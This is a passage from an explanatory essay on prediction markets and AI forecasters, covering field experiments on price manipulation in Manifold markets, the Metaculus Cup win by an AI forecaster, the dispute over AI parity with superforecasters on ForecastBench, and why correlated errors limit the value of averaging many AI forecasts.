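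Employers can forbid more than the law does, but most have been slow to act. Semafor asked more than 100 companies, banks, law firms and others, and found that few had explicit rules on prediction markets (*Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets*, March 2026). One exception was OpenAI, whose policy forbids employees to use its confidential information for personal gain and mentions prediction markets by name.

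### How long a false price lasts

A manipulator, who needs no special knowledge, trades to change the displayed probability, perhaps to make a company look likely to win a race or a rival look dangerous. In theory she loses money to better-informed traders, who push the price back. A laboratory experiment that Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter published in 2006 supports this. They paid some traders extra for a higher price, and the other traders allowed for the bias well enough that prices were no less accurate.

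Laboratory markets usually have only a few traders, often students, who bet on abstract questions that end quickly. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested manipulation on a working site. Between December 2023 and April 2024 they randomly assigned 817 Manifold markets, many of them about AI, to three groups. They pushed the price up by five percentage points in one group, down by five in another, and left the third alone. No bet cost more than 200 units of Manifold's play money, an amount users could then buy for $2.

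The bets created a ten-point gap between the first two groups. The gap was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Other traders had undone a quarter of the manipulation in the first week and less than half of it in two months, even though automated programs that search for mispriced contracts do a large share of the trading on Manifold.

One explanation is that traders learn from the price. Somebody who sees a market at 55% may infer that other people know something, and raise her own estimate. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulation, the price never returns to its earlier level if traders simply adopt it as their belief. Even when nobody learned from the price, 11 cautious simulated traders undid only about 40% of the push, because each would bet only a limited amount against it.

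Markets differed in how quickly they recovered.

| Type of market | Share of the push undone after a week |
|---|---|
| Fewer traders than the median | 17% |
| More traders than the median | 33% |
| No matching question on Metaculus | 23% |
| Matching question on Metaculus | 47% |
| Less trading than the median in the previous day | 19% |
| More trading than the median in the previous day | 51% |

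Only the last comparison is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, though the other two come close. Busy markets may also recover faster for reasons unrelated to the number of trades. Still, the Metaculus result fits the idea that traders rely less on the price when they can check it against another forecast.

A follow-up experiment used 110 Manifold markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars. Moving a price by four points cost an average of $15.72, and some of the effect was still visible six days later. Both experiments used small pushes, which keep prices plausible. A jump from 20% to 80% might attract more scrutiny and disappear sooner. But a small push can matter a lot when the estimated risk is low, since adding five points doubles a 5% estimate.

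### Why thin AI markets are more exposed

A manipulator can create a false price for little money with the market maker from the previous section. Suppose the sponsor has set *b* at 100 and the right price for a contract on an AI incident is 10 cents. A manipulator buys about 46 Yes contracts for $5.72, which moves the price from 10 cents to 15. Since the contracts are worth 10 cents each, she can expect $4.63 back, so she loses $1.09 on average.

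A trader who knows that 10 cents is the right price can expect to earn the same $1.09 by pushing the price back. But she has to put up about $41 and gets nothing until the question settles. At 5% interest, that $41 would earn more than $1.09 in under seven months. In a market a hundred times as deep, the manipulation would cost $109 and a trader who corrected it could expect to earn that amount, which is worth somebody's time if the question settles soon.

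Markets on AI questions tend to be thinly traded and to run for years, and both features give traders less reason to correct a wrong price. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded markets with fewer than ten traders and those that would settle after 2025, and they suspected that the long-running ones would be easier to manipulate. Manifold's market on serious damage to a major company had seven traders, too few for their sample.

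Someone who could cheaply manipulate a seven-person market may not bother, since few people see its forecast. The danger grows if a journalist or a regulator starts to quote it. They can first check who moved the price. A jump that came from one account, with no news and no change on a similar question elsewhere, deserves little weight. In a poll, the organiser can limit the damage by taking the median, though this fails if one person can open many accounts.

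### The record of AI forecasters

AI forecasters are programs built around language models. They read the news, gather data and produce a probability, usually with written reasons. On 5 September 2026 one of them became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth. The topics included the price of oil, the spread of a hantavirus outbreak and new limits on building data centres, according to Hindustan Times.

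Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, built the winning program with under 150 hours of work and a couple of thousand dollars. It beat programs from four start-ups that had together raised more than $15 million. Luck helps anyone who wins a contest of this size, but the program was also leading a separate contest for AI systems, so its win is less likely to have been pure luck.

Some AI forecasters have made money too. FutureSearch, whose program finished fifth, had earned 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio at Kalshi by betting where its AI's forecast differed from the price. One of the developers behind Preseen, a firm that missed the top five, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is weak evidence of what a typical AI trader earns.

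The people in the Cup were not necessarily the best human forecasters, and the contest lasts only four months. Yann Riviere, who forecasts for the start-up Mantic, thinks humans still have an edge when forecasting years ahead, though AI forecasters have not existed long enough for a proper test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that in Metaculus's quarterly contests, the paid professionals have beaten the AI systems by a large margin every time.

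### The dispute over parity

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that several AI models had caught up with superforecasters on its ForecastBench test. This result is harder to interpret because the human forecasts date from July 2024, and the models answered different questions at a different time. The institute has to estimate statistically how the superforecasters would have done on the newer questions. Good Judgment, a company that has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that this estimate becomes less reliable every month.

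Its second objection is that the superforecasters in the test worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they usually form teams, argue and revise. The objection seems fair, because team polls did well in the earlier tournaments. The models matched individual forecasters at a single point in time, and nobody has shown that they match a good team.

A third objection is that AI forecasters may copy the market. ForecastBench gives models the market prices for some questions, and forecasts by one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. A program that repeats the price will score as well as the market without adding any information. The result is for a single outdated model, but its successors could have the same problem.

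Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test of an AI system on American interest-rate decisions. The system did about as well as the market, but according to its own explanations, market prices were a main source. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters gave a 100% chance of a cut, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was briefly below 90%. This gap is weaker evidence than it sounds, because when the cut came, a forecast of 100% had a Brier score of 0 and one of 92% had a score of 0.006.

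The Metaculus Cup partly addresses the complaint about old data, because people and programs forecast the same questions over the same months. Good Judgment proposes another contest with public forecasts and new questions from decision-makers, and the institute plans a new round with superforecasters. Until then, it is reasonable to treat a good AI system as about as accurate as a strong individual on questions that settle within a few months. For questions about AI itself, matching superforecasters is a modest standard, because those in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI even more than the experts did.

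### Whether AI forecasters have the same blind spots

AI forecasters can prevent the errors that arise when people stop updating their forecasts. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. An organiser could rerun an AI forecaster every morning on questions that people once answered and then forgot, and have it check related forecasts for contradictions.

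However, cheap forecasts will not protect the thinnest markets from manipulation. A new forecast costs a few dollars, which is more than the $1.09 its owner could expect to earn by correcting the price in the earlier example.

AI forecasters also can't use information that nobody has published. In August 2026 an AI forecaster would have found no news of the Medicare breach, but a person with industry contacts might have heard a rumour, as OpenAI's researchers did about rival work on the Millennium problems.

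AI forecasters may also reason like people. Claude gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis a 0.05% chance over a 40-day window. The Metaculus median of 2035 implied about 0.9% for a window of that length, so a proof in that window favours the crowd's forecast over Claude's by about 17 to 1. Alpöge found his proof with Claude, but a model answering a forecasting question has no access to its work for other users.

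Claude's figure is close to what the problem's history alone would suggest. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula, puts the chance of a first success after *n* failures at 1/(*n* + 2). After 167 years without a proof, that is about 0.6% for the next year and 0.065% for 40 days. Whether or not Claude reasoned this way, its figure makes almost no allowance for the rapid progress of that autumn. Many of the human experts who gave low forecasts for the Millennium problems had relied on the same kind of history. One forecast is too little to judge AI systems in general, but in this case Claude had a larger version of the crowd's blind spot.

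### Why ten similar forecasters help little

Averaging several AI forecasters can fix such errors if the errors are unrelated, because some forecasts will be too high when others are too low. But if the forecasters all use the same articles and run on the same few language models, their forecasts will often all be too low at the same time.

Suppose each of *n* forecasters has a typical error of *s* percentage points (the standard deviation), and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is *r*. The typical error of their average is

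*s* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

The second term shrinks as forecasters join, but the first does not depend on *n* at all. The table takes *s* as 10 points.

| Correlation between errors | Error of the average of 10 | Error of the average of 100 | Number of independent forecasters as good as the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 points | 1.0 point | 10 |
| 0.2 | 5.3 points | 4.6 points | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 points | 7.1 points | 1.8 |
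| 0.8 | 9.1 points | 9.0 points | 1.2 |

With a correlation of 0.8, ten programs are barely better than one, and another ninety would reduce the error by only a tenth of a point. Ten forecasts of 3% are therefore only slightly stronger evidence than one, though a reader may mistake their agreement for strong support.

Adding a forecaster who makes different errors helps much more. Suppose the ten programs whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are joined by one person whose errors have a correlation of only 0.2 with theirs. If she is as accurate as each program and gets half the total weight, the typical error of the combined forecast falls from 9.1 points to 7.4. Even if her typical error is 13 points, the combined error is 8.7, so a forecaster who is worse than every program can still improve the result.

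Some developers already try to make their systems less alike. Hindustan Times reports that the best systems combine language models from several companies, which research different parts of a question and then debate the answer. Mantic gives its program paywalled data. Debate could undo some of this variety if the models agree for the wrong reason, so recording each model's forecast before the debate is safer.

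Once enough questions have settled, an organiser can estimate how closely the AI forecasters' errors are correlated. Comparing the forecasts themselves would be misleading, because two excellent forecasters will give similar probabilities simply by being close to the truth. Until then, it is sensible to count all the programs that run on one language model as roughly one forecaster, to hide market prices from some of them, and to publish the human and AI medians separately.
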